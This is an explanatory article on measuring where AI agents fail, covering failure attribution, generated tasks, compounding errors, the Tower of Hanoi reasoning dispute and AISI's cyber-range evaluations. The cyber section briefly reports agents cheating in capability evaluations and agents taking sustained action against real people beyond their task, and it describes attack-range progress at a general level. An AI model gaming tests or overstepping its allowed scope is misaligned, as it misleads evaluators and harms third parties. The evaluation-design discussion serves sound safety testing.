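Newer models haven't solved the problem. *ReCast* (2026) had three 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, go through runs from both benchmarks step by step. They picked the right step in about 11–32% of cases, depending on the model and the set of runs, so an examiner who acted on the models' first choice would usually repair the wrong step.

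One reason to supply intermediate answers is that, as *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out, later steps inherit an earlier error and can look worse than the step that caused it. If the robot picks up the wrong key, the log shows one unremarkable grasp followed by many failed attempts at the lock. Supplying the right key would show that the robot can open the door.

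The accuracy figures also depend on which mistake is blamed for a failure. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Zhang and colleagues define the invention as the decisive error because it is the earliest mistake whose correction would save the run. Chen and colleagues blame the checker because the run could still have been saved until the check. An examiner who can intervene can instead report that correcting either step would have been enough. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly allows for several steps having led to a run's failure.

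One can read the log to pick out a few suspect steps, then test them by intervening in new runs. *Dittany* (2026) describes an earlier system, DoVer, that works this way. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, however, rerunning added only three percentage points, probably because the suspects came from the log and rerunning could not help when the true cause wasn't among them. The correct labels also came from experts reading the runs, so if an intervention had shown that the experts were wrong about a step, the benchmark would have counted that result as a mistake.

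## Generating fresh tasks and raising the depth

Many of the apparent composition failures in the audit by Wang and colleagues came from wrong reference answers or from roadmaps that didn't lead to a solution. An examiner can avoid most of these faults by having a program write the tasks, because the program can also compute the right answer and check that one exists. In *procedural generation*, the program keeps the features under test fixed and varies the rest at random. A model can't have memorised a task that didn't exist before the test, and the examiner can change one feature while keeping the rest the same.

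*RLVE* (2025), a framework for training language models on generated tasks, builds each kind of task from a template for the wording, a program that generates random problems, and a verifier program that checks the answers. A whole number sets the difficulty. In the sorting task, for example, a higher number gives the model a longer list.

### A generator for the key-and-door world

Suppose the house has two rooms of 5 by 5 cells. The program puts the robot and the key in different cells of the first room, picks one of four directions for the robot to face, puts the door in one of five places in the dividing wall, and puts the green square anywhere in the second room. This gives 25 × 24 × 4 × 5 × 25 = 300,000 different houses. The examiner sets the other features, such as whether the door is locked, how often the lock turns, how many obstacles there are, and how much time the robot has.

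Obstacles can make a house unsolvable, so the program checks each house with a breadth-first search. The search starts from the opening state and lists every state the robot can reach in one action, then in two, and so on. If it runs out of new states before the robot reaches the green square, the program discards the house. Otherwise, the search gives the length of the shortest solution, which the examiner can use to set the time limit.

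The program can check that the house requires the part under test by removing "pick up the key" from the list of actions and searching again. If it still finds a route, perhaps through a gap in the wall, it discards the house.

The program can also compute the best possible chance of success, which the examiner needs in order to calculate the failure rate δ. For example, if the time limit allows two tries at a lock that turns nine times in ten, that chance is 1 − 0.1² = 99%.

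To test one part, the program makes two copies of a house that differ only in that part, such as one with a locked door and one with the same door unlocked. The locked house also takes more moves, because the robot has to fetch the key. A third house, with an unlocked door and a longer route, shows how much of the difference comes from the extra moves. In this example, the lock is oiled, Gap acts as if locked doors open without a key, and Slip gets one move in twenty wrong.

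| House | Moves needed | Gap succeeds | Slip succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door unlocked | 10 | 100% | 60% |
| Same house, door locked | 16 | 0% | 44% |
| Door unlocked, longer route | 16 | 100% | 44% |

Without the third house, Slip's drop from 60% to 44% could look like a weakness with locks.

### How many houses to test

Suppose one robot succeeds in 80% of the houses that a generator can produce and another succeeds in 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the examiner needs about 200 houses for each robot:

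n = (1.96 √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1))² / 0.1² ≈ 199.

Here 0.85 is the average of the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection.

Comparing one robot with a fixed standard takes fewer houses. With 100 houses and a pass mark of 86, a robot with a true success rate of 80% passes about 8% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% fails about 7% of the time. With 25 houses, there is about a 10% chance that the weaker robot succeeds in 23 or more, and about the same chance that the stronger robot succeeds in 20 or fewer.

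Matched pairs also reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of unlocked houses and 80% of locked ones. In 12% of pairs it fails in only the locked house, and in 2% it fails in only the unlocked one. Detecting the difference then takes about 108 pairs, compared with 199 unrelated houses of each kind, because most of the other differences between houses cancel out.

The examiner needs that many different houses, because two hundred runs in one house measure only how the robot does in that house. If the robot and the house are both deterministic, every run would give the same result.

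### Generated puzzles and worlds with unknown rules

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of more than 100 task generators for language models, each with its own verifier, covering subjects such as algebra, geometry, logic and common games. Users can adjust the difficulty, and frontier models struggled with the harder settings when the library came out in May 2025. *TRON* (2026) does the same for questions about images, with 520 environments.

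A single difficulty number is convenient for training but less useful for diagnosis. In a generated house, "difficulty 7" might combine a larger room, more obstacles and a second key, and any of these could cause a failure. An examiner needs a separate setting for each.

In these collections, the model usually reads the rules before it starts, but other tests require an agent to work them out by acting. AutumnBench, the set of grid worlds in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, includes simple video games, simulations of growing plants and sandcastles, and the strategy game Nim. After exploring a world, the agent takes one of three kinds of test. In one, the agent has to detect a rule change that happens partway through. The other two involve hidden frames and goal states.

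Asking an agent to detect a changed rule is a useful test of a single part of its knowledge, because an agent that didn't know the old rule has nothing to compare the new behaviour with. But an agent that knew the rule can still fail the test if it never tries an action that would reveal the change.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the agent even less help. The agent receives no instructions and has to explore each world, infer its goal, learn how the world works, and plan. People could solve all the environments, while frontier AI systems scored below 1% as of March 2026. This figure predates GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't describe the best current models.

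Even for the models it does describe, the score doesn't show which of the four abilities was missing. An agent that learned all the rules but misidentified the goal could score as badly as one that learned nothing. An agent can also lose points for taking more actions than people do. To separate these causes, an examiner could state the goal in one version of the task and the rules in another.

### Depth as a dial

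A generator can make the house deeper by adding rooms, each with a locked door and its key. Every room requires the same parts of the robot's knowledge, so a deeper house requires nothing new. But mistakes compound over rooms, as Slip's did over moves. If the robot gets through each room 99% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of success is 90% for 10 rooms, 37% for 100, and 0.004% for 1,000. A robot that fails in nearly two-thirds of 100-room houses may therefore have all the knowledge it needs.

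Under this model, doubling the depth squares the chance of success. A robot that succeeds in 80% of ten-room houses should succeed in 64% of twenty-room houses and 41% of forty-room houses. Gap doesn't fit this pattern because it stops at the first locked door in every house. A robot that can handle one key but mixes up two would do well with one room and much worse with two. If success falls faster than the squaring rule predicts, the robot may be getting less reliable as it goes on, or the deeper houses may contain something new.

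The model is a baseline, and real agents often depart from it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, concludes that nobody has confirmed independent compounding as a law. The evidence it reviews suggests instead that runs either go well or go badly wrong, for reasons researchers can't yet predict reliably.

Patterns are also hard to find in very deep tasks, because nearly every run fails. An agent that fails all 25 of its runs could still have a true success rate of 11%. The examiner learns more at depths where the agent succeeds on only some runs.

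### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to find out why accuracy fell as the running-total task went on, even when the models were given the plan and the knowledge. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, the models made more mistakes at that same turn.

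Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so these weren't just old errors carried forward. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues then looked for the largest number of words whose values a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six. This table shows the results for four reasoning models, with the per-step error rate each would need if all its steps were equally reliable.

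| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

On a test of single steps, all four would score above 99.8%, so telling them apart would take thousands of questions. The long task magnifies the difference. But a model can add numbers in any order or in groups, so 2,176 words don't necessarily require 2,176 steps that each depend on the one before.

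Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, used a task without that shortcut. They had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit number, by making 196 tool calls in order. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model only had to carry four numbers from call to call and put them in the right places. With one provider, it reached an answer in 34 runs and was right in 21 of them (62%).

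Another 71 runs with that provider ended with no answer. Pai and Xian exclude them because some were aborted development runs, but in others the model looped or stopped early. If all 71 count as failures, the success rate is 20%, and the implied reliability per call falls from 99.8% to 99.2%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how unfinished runs are counted.

Neither figure describes the errors well, because the errors weren't independent. In seven long runs, the model jumped from round 39 of the procedure to round 48, which it never did in a successful run. Nearly half of the 71 unfinished runs stopped within the first 24 calls. Pai and Xian also found that success collapsed when the provider's software left the model's earlier reasoning out of its input. An examiner could easily mistake this for a fault in the model.

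### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple used depth to argue that reasoning models have fundamental limits. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles:

- In *Tower of Hanoi*, the model moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
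- In *Checkers Jumping*, n red and n blue pieces swap sides along a line with one empty space. This takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In *River Crossing*, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- In *Blocks World*, the model rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

The models had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and a program checked every move. On all four puzzles, accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size. On Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were mostly well below their output limit.

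Two other results seemed to count against the models. Including the solution method in the prompt hardly helped them on Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

One objection was that some of the puzzles were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues had increased the number of pairs in River Crossing but left the boat's capacity at three, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the models had received zero for not solving these puzzles. A solvability check would have caught the mistake.

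Lawsen's other main objection was that long solutions don't fit in the output. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000, which is over the 64,000-token limit. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials.

The Decoder reports that Lawsen later called the comment, written mostly by Claude Opus, a joke full of errors. But Lawrence Chan also raises both objections in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, where he describes rerunning part of the experiment. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task was too long to do by hand, gave the correct method, and then wrote an incorrect list of moves without working through it. Chan argues that this also explains why the models wrote less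 reasoning on large puzzles.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended the Apple result in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He accepts that output limits matter for the largest puzzles, but points out that the models already failed with eight disks, where the solution takes 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen also acknowledges, in the corrected comment, that most models collapsed before nine disks, well below the output limit. Marcus had conceded in an earlier article, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM, that many people make mistakes with eight disks too.

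Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response, removing the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also reported that the first mistake usually came early, around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. In River Crossing, most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output length can't be the whole explanation. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks on and often moving back and forth without progress.

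On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than the Apple results suggest. It reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. This takes up to 200 moves, but the solution is repetitive because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. So the number of moves is a poor measure for comparing the difficulty of different puzzles, or even of different versions of the same puzzle.

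### What the collapse shows

A model's success rate on Tower of Hanoi can collapse as disks are added even if its error rate per move stays constant. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles, which is what we would expect if it made each move correctly 99.3% of the time. At that rate, it would solve 43% with seven disks, 3% with nine, and 0.1% with ten. The 18.2% figure is uncertain because it probably means 4 successes in 22 usable attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 40%.

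A constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain the model's mistakes. With 10 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake, but with 12 disks it made one within 50 moves. If every move were equally reliable, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both puzzles. The model may have stopped working through the moves on the larger puzzles, as Chan observed.

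The models seem to have known the method, since they could state it and write a program for it, and including it in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues count the failure to carry it out as a limit on reasoning, while Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't confuse execution failures with an inability to reason. On either view, an examiner can predict that these models would make mistakes in long solutions written out step by step, but can't infer that they didn't know how to solve the puzzle.

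### Later models on the same puzzles

By November 2025, a language-model system had solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how the system made each move in a separate call, collecting answers until one led the others by a set number of votes. It also discarded answers that showed signs of being unreliable.

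Voting works well when mistakes are rare and independent. Suppose a model gets each move wrong 8% of the time and always gives the same wrong answer. With a required lead of six votes, the wrong answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + (0.92/0.08)⁶),

or about 1 in 2.3 million. But if the model gets a particular move wrong 60% of the time, the correct answer wins only 8% of the votes, compared with 40% of single attempts. Asking for a larger lead makes this worse.

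Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found both kinds of error. They gave models the solution strategy and asked for one move at a time, with only the current position as input. On Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step for puzzles of up to 12 disks. On Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but on larger boards o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few steps wrong more than half the time.

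The solution was to ask for eight moves at a time whenever single-move answers disagreed, and then to combine predictions that started from the current position and from the previous one. This table compares the two methods for GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort.

| Pieces of each colour | Moves | One move at a time, with voting | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
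| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

Depth alone can't explain the voting results, because GPT-5.2 did much better with 16 pieces than with 13 or 15. It stopped at particular positions, as a robot with a missing part would. But it didn't lack the part entirely, since it could often make the same moves if it started a few moves earlier. A component test that began at one of these positions would have underestimated GPT-5.2. The household robot had the opposite problem, doing better from clean starting states than in a full run. The difficult positions also differed between models, so they weren't just the hardest positions in the puzzle.

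Newer models also do better without this kind of help, at least on Blocks World. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds on the puzzle and that its reasoning grows in proportion to the complexity of the plan. In the 2025 experiments, the models had begun to reason less as the puzzles got harder, but the newer result shows that this decline was not a permanent feature of reasoning models. However, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested nine kinds of adjustable puzzle, still describes a sharp collapse on Tower of Hanoi once the solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of.

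### Learning the generator instead of the part

Fresh tasks prevent a model from memorising answers, but it can still learn habits that work only for one generator. If every generated house has a locked door, a robot can succeed by always fetching the key without checking the door. The 300,000 houses don't prevent this, because the same habit works in all of them. The matched pairs reveal the habit if the time limit is tight. With a limit of ten moves, a robot that fetches the key in the unlocked house fails because it needs 16.

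This problem is likely to grow, because developers use generators for training as well as testing. Stojanovski and colleagues built their generators for both purposes, and *RLVE* and *TRON* generate new problems throughout training. A model trained with one of these generators has trained on thousands of problems similar to the test questions, though not on the exact questions. Familiarity can also come from ordinary text. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models did worse on River Crossing than on Tower of Hanoi partly because large River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web.

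An examiner can check for this with a second generator, preferably written by someone else, that tests the same part in a different form. Turning a valve that needs the right handle takes much the same knowledge as opening a door that needs the right key. If the robot does well with doors but badly with valves, it may have learned something specific to the first generator. It may also have trouble recognising or gripping a valve, so the new generator needs its own component tests. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* made a similar check by disguising Blocks World, and Gemini 3.0 Pro still performed well.

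Generated worlds also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Their rules are complete, and a program can check whether each move is right. An agent booking a trip has many more possible actions, several good plans, and a user who may change the request. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Some of their findings do carry over, since they also observed agents making more mistakes after earlier ones in simulated household tasks, online shopping and general question answering.

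## Locating the step that stops an agent in dangerous-capability tests

Governments and AI developers test models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Such an attack takes many different steps, so testing one skill can't show whether a model could carry out the whole attack. Testers therefore also use *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent works towards a goal such as taking control of a certain group of computers. Experts usually build a range by hand to resemble a real organisation, so it is more realistic than a generated house or puzzle but harder to vary.

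In its latest results, published on 1 December 2026 as *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that these two OpenAI models solved its hardest range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. These results show how fast the models have improved, but a success rate of 0% or 100% doesn't show which step is the hardest. AISI's earlier ranges are more useful for that because models got part of the way through them.

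### A range with no planted route

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional commercial research company. In earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak path for the models to find. Here it planted none and told the models only to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI took five months to create the range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it finished.

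A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 of 12 runs about one time in twenty. Leaving out unfinished runs can also raise the measured rate, as it did in the MD5 experiment, if the model was stuck in some of them.

Without a planted route, testers have no fixed list of steps to score. They can still check for intermediate states, such as control of one of the network's three separately managed parts, but they don't know beforehand which skills a run will need. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. If Sol failed because it can't do this kind of research, a list of standard hacking skills would not have included the skill it lacked.

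A misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so their success doesn't show that they would have managed that stage. The range also had no security staff responding to alerts, so the runs give no evidence about whether the models could have got past them.

Agents also find their own workarounds. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how an agent completed a step before crediting it with the skill.

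### Counting steps on the earlier ranges

AISI's two earlier ranges do have planted routes. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and "Cooling Tower" has 7 steps on an industrial control system. Both routes begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, so the ranges don't test how an agent would get in.

The score is the number of steps an agent completes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, explain that the agent learns whether it has finished the whole task but gets no signal about partial progress. The step count therefore measures progress for the tester without helping the agent.

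*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million raised the number of completed steps by up to 59%. The best single run completed 22 of 32 steps. On the industrial range, the newest models completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps, and no run completed more than 3.

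In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps on the company network, completing them in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. This table shows average progress on that range.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 |
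| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 |

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across ten runs, but its three complete runs raised that figure. They account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven runs averaged about 18. Neither average shows where the agent usually stopped or which step was difficult. The next table gives two invented sets of ten runs that both match the published results.

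| | Complete runs | Last step completed in the other seven | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | 3 | 17, 17, 18, 18, 18, 18, 18 | 22 |
| Scattered stops | 3 | 6, 10, 14, 18, 22, 26, 28 | 22 |

In the first set, eight runs reach step 19 and only three get past it, so the tester should examine that step. In the second, seven different steps each stop one run, as we would expect from an agent like Slip. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs to know how many runs reached each step and how many of those completed it.

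### Steps that a run never reaches

A run that ends at step 10 gives no evidence about steps 11 to 32. In its first results on Cooling Tower, for example, Mythos Preview could not complete the range. AISI explains that it got stuck in the sections with ordinary office technology, so the failure didn't show how well it would have done on the industrial sections. Someone who saw only that the model failed might have concluded that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

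Testers can make a similar mistake with a long range by counting unreached steps as failures. In the invented set with one obstacle, only three of the ten runs reach step 25, and all three complete it. Counting the other seven as failures gives a success rate of 30%, while counting only the runs that reached the step gives 100%. The 100% figure is the right kind of measurement but very uncertain, because an agent that can do the step half the time would have a one in eight chance of succeeding in all three runs. The three runs may also have arrived in a better position than the others would have.

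Tests provide less evidence about later steps, even when no step is difficult, because fewer runs reach them. If an agent completes each step 95% of the time and stops at its first failure, only about two in ten runs reach step 32. A tester who wants ten attempts at that step would need about 49 runs from the start.

Testers can use fewer resources by starting some runs later in the chain. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute builds its ranges from virtual machines, simulated computers whose state a tester can usually save and restore. In principle, the tester could save the network after step 19 and begin ten new runs there. The agent would also need anything it would have gained from the earlier steps, such as passwords and notes about the network. As with the household robot, a clean start may be easier than the situation the agent would have created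 for itself, so these runs would test the later steps but not the transition into them.

A person can also help the agent past an obstacle during a run. In AISI's version, an expert gives the agent hints between its actions to see how close it is to a solution. Ghanem describes the result as qualitative. If the agent can finish after one hint, the tester has probably found the only serious obstacle. But hints need the same controls as other forms of help.

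### Steps of unequal size

An average number of completed steps gives every step equal weight. The best run in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* completed 22 of 32 steps (69%), but those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the full task's 14 hours (43%). If these were the first 22 steps, they would take an expert an average of about 16 minutes each, compared with about 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten. Completing five more steps would then represent less than an hour and a half of expert work near the beginning, but about four hours near the end.

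Counting expert hours instead of steps has its own problems. AISI's April report estimated that the whole range would take a person 20 hours, not 14. More importantly, the steps that take people longest aren't always the hardest for a model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows how poorly predicted difficulty can match results. The security company sorted 226 challenges on real software and hardware by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. The predictions did hold for the most difficult group, in which neither model solved any challenge.

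Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends a scoring system for single tasks to cover whole operations. An overall score is useful for comparing models, but to find the step that stops an agent, a tester needs the separate results for each step, which don't depend on how anyone weights the steps.

### How the stopping point moves with the budget

Claude Opus 4.6 stopped after about 10 steps on average with 10 million tokens, and after about 16 with 100 million. Nothing about the model's knowledge had changed. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a log-linear relationship, in which multiplying the budget by a fixed amount adds a fixed number of steps:

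average steps ≈ a + b × log₁₀(budget).

For Opus 4.6, b is about 6, so doubling the budget adds roughly two steps. The study found no sign of a plateau up to 100 million tokens. The step where a run ended may therefore have been no harder than the others, and the agent may have run out of tokens.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results on a set of separate hacking tasks, six of which would take an expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. A tester who had seen only the limited runs might have looked for a missing skill in the sixth task, when the model only needed more tokens.

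AISI keeps the low limit on these tasks because without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the task length at which they begin to fail. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but it also causes some of the failures AISI measures.

Results on the Zero Energy range show how much the choice of limit can affect the success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. With a limit of 50 million tokens, at least half of its 12 successes would have become failures, giving a success rate of 50% or less, unless the model had used fewer tokens.

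McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of larger token budgets on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, medicine and general-knowledge problems. On some benchmarks, scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets, while on others the gains were small. Dividing a budget among several separate attempts helped least on tasks in which an agent works in a lasting environment, such as a code repository. Ten runs of 10 million tokens therefore can't replace one run of 100 million on a long cyber range. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores at several token budgets and comparing generations of models at the same budgets.

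Testers can investigate an obstacle by rerunning the task with a larger token budget. If most runs stop at step 19 with 10 million tokens but get further with 100 million, the budget was probably the limit. If they still stop there, the agent more likely lacks part of the knowledge that the step needs, or the step itself may be faulty.

Internet access, like the number of tokens, can affect where an agent stops. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in a cyber test had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. The institute had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then resumed most testing with real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. An agent may now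 stop at a step it would previously have passed by looking something up, so testers have to allow for this when comparing results from before and after the change.

### Obstacles that last only a few months

No model released up to February 2026 had completed more than 3 of the industrial range's 7 steps in a single run. By May, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts. It had also completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the April version. AISI concludes that testers can see notable improvements without a new model release.

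These results are only weak evidence of a change between the two versions. If both were equally good at the company network, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as 3 against 6 successes more than a third of the time. On the industrial range, if the April version also had ten attempts, a difference of three successes would occur by chance about one time in five. The improvement since February is much clearer, because a model went from completing fewer than half the steps at best to finishing the range several times.

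The Zero Energy range lasted no longer. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to remain unsolved for a lot longer, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI tested them. A report that a certain step stops "current models" can therefore be out of date within months. It is more useful if it names the model's exact version, budget and tools.

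### Testing the components separately

Testers can also divide a dangerous ability into parts and test each one separately. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) proposes organising cyber tests by the phases of a complete attack. This helps testers notice phases they have no test for, which they could easily miss if they chose tasks one at a time. It also shows defenders where targeted measures might help.

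In chemistry and biology, AISI reports separate results for answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. Models now outperform PhD-level experts on all three. Because each test begins with a new problem, these results can't show whether a model could use these abilities in sequence to complete a project.

Irregular used both designs to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its "atomic" challenges test single skills in three areas, including evasion (avoiding detection). Its CyScenarioBench scenarios require a model to carry out a whole attack. The table shows these results next to AISI's for Zero Energy.

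| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

The atomic results pointed to a small difference between the models, but the difference on long tasks was larger. Part of this comes from small errors compounding over many steps. But Astra had a perfect score in two of the three areas and still failed 41% of its scenario runs. Those failures must come from evasion, trouble combining skills, or steps that the atomic challenges don't represent well, and the overall success rate doesn't show which.

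Astra did about twice as well as Sol on the scenarios, but its evasion score was nearly the same, so the gain probably came from something other than better evasion. If every scenario had included one evasion step as difficult as the atomic challenges, with no second try, Astra would have succeeded about 52% of the time at most. It succeeded 59% of the time, so some scenarios probably have a way around that step or allow another attempt.

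Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a design that could connect the two kinds of result. The design has three nested levels: a single task, a path of several steps, and a full campaign with several possible paths. Each scenario comes from an *attack tree*, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. Irregular labels the steps with the abilities they need, which gives testers much the same information as a Q-matrix. The benchmark also records how agents fail, for example by choosing the wrong branch or losing track of earlier information. Irregular says its measurements of how errors build up over long runs are still coarse.

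Irregular argues that models often perform well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in order. Task-only tests hide this failure, so a tester who relies on them will overestimate what a model can do. This contradicts Irregular's conclusion that such tests underestimate the risk, though they may still understate how much risk *increases* from one model to the next, as they would have done with Sol and Astra.

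### Finding the gap

Component tests are better for locating a missing part, as long as it is on the tester's list. The agent attempts each part separately, whatever else it gets wrong, whereas an agent that gets stuck early in a long range can't be tested on the later steps. The atomic challenges showed that evasion was Astra's weakest area, which its perfect record on Zero Energy could not have shown. But component tests can't detect composition failures or parts that the tester hasn't thought of. Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which would have been hard to predict from its scores of 94% and 85%.

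A stronger design tests the same parts both alone and in chains. *RangeFactory* (2026) provides much of what this requires by automatically building ranges from separate environments, each with a known vulnerability. It produced 287 attack chains in 1,148 versions and checked that each version worked. Since each link starts as a separate environment, a tester could give it to an agent alone, then place it early in one chain and late in another. If the agent fails at the link everywhere, it probably lacks the knowledge that link requires. If it fails only late in a chain, the cause is more likely to be the budget, accumulated errors, or the state that earlier steps left.

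In *RangeFactory*'s tests, agents had much more trouble continuing an attack than gaining their first foothold, and they did better when given more information about the task. This suggests that some could carry out later steps but struggled to work out what to do next, like the language models that needed only a roadmap to solve a mathematics problem.

Automatically built chains may leave out some of the connections that make a real network difficult. Ghanem's example is a document on one machine that reveals how another part of the network works. A program that joins ready-made vulnerabilities will rarely create a clue like this, so an agent could do well on every generated chain and still fail to use what it finds in a real network. Testers would still need some ranges that experts build as a whole, even though failures there are harder to trace.

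## What a pass or a failure justifies in a safety decision

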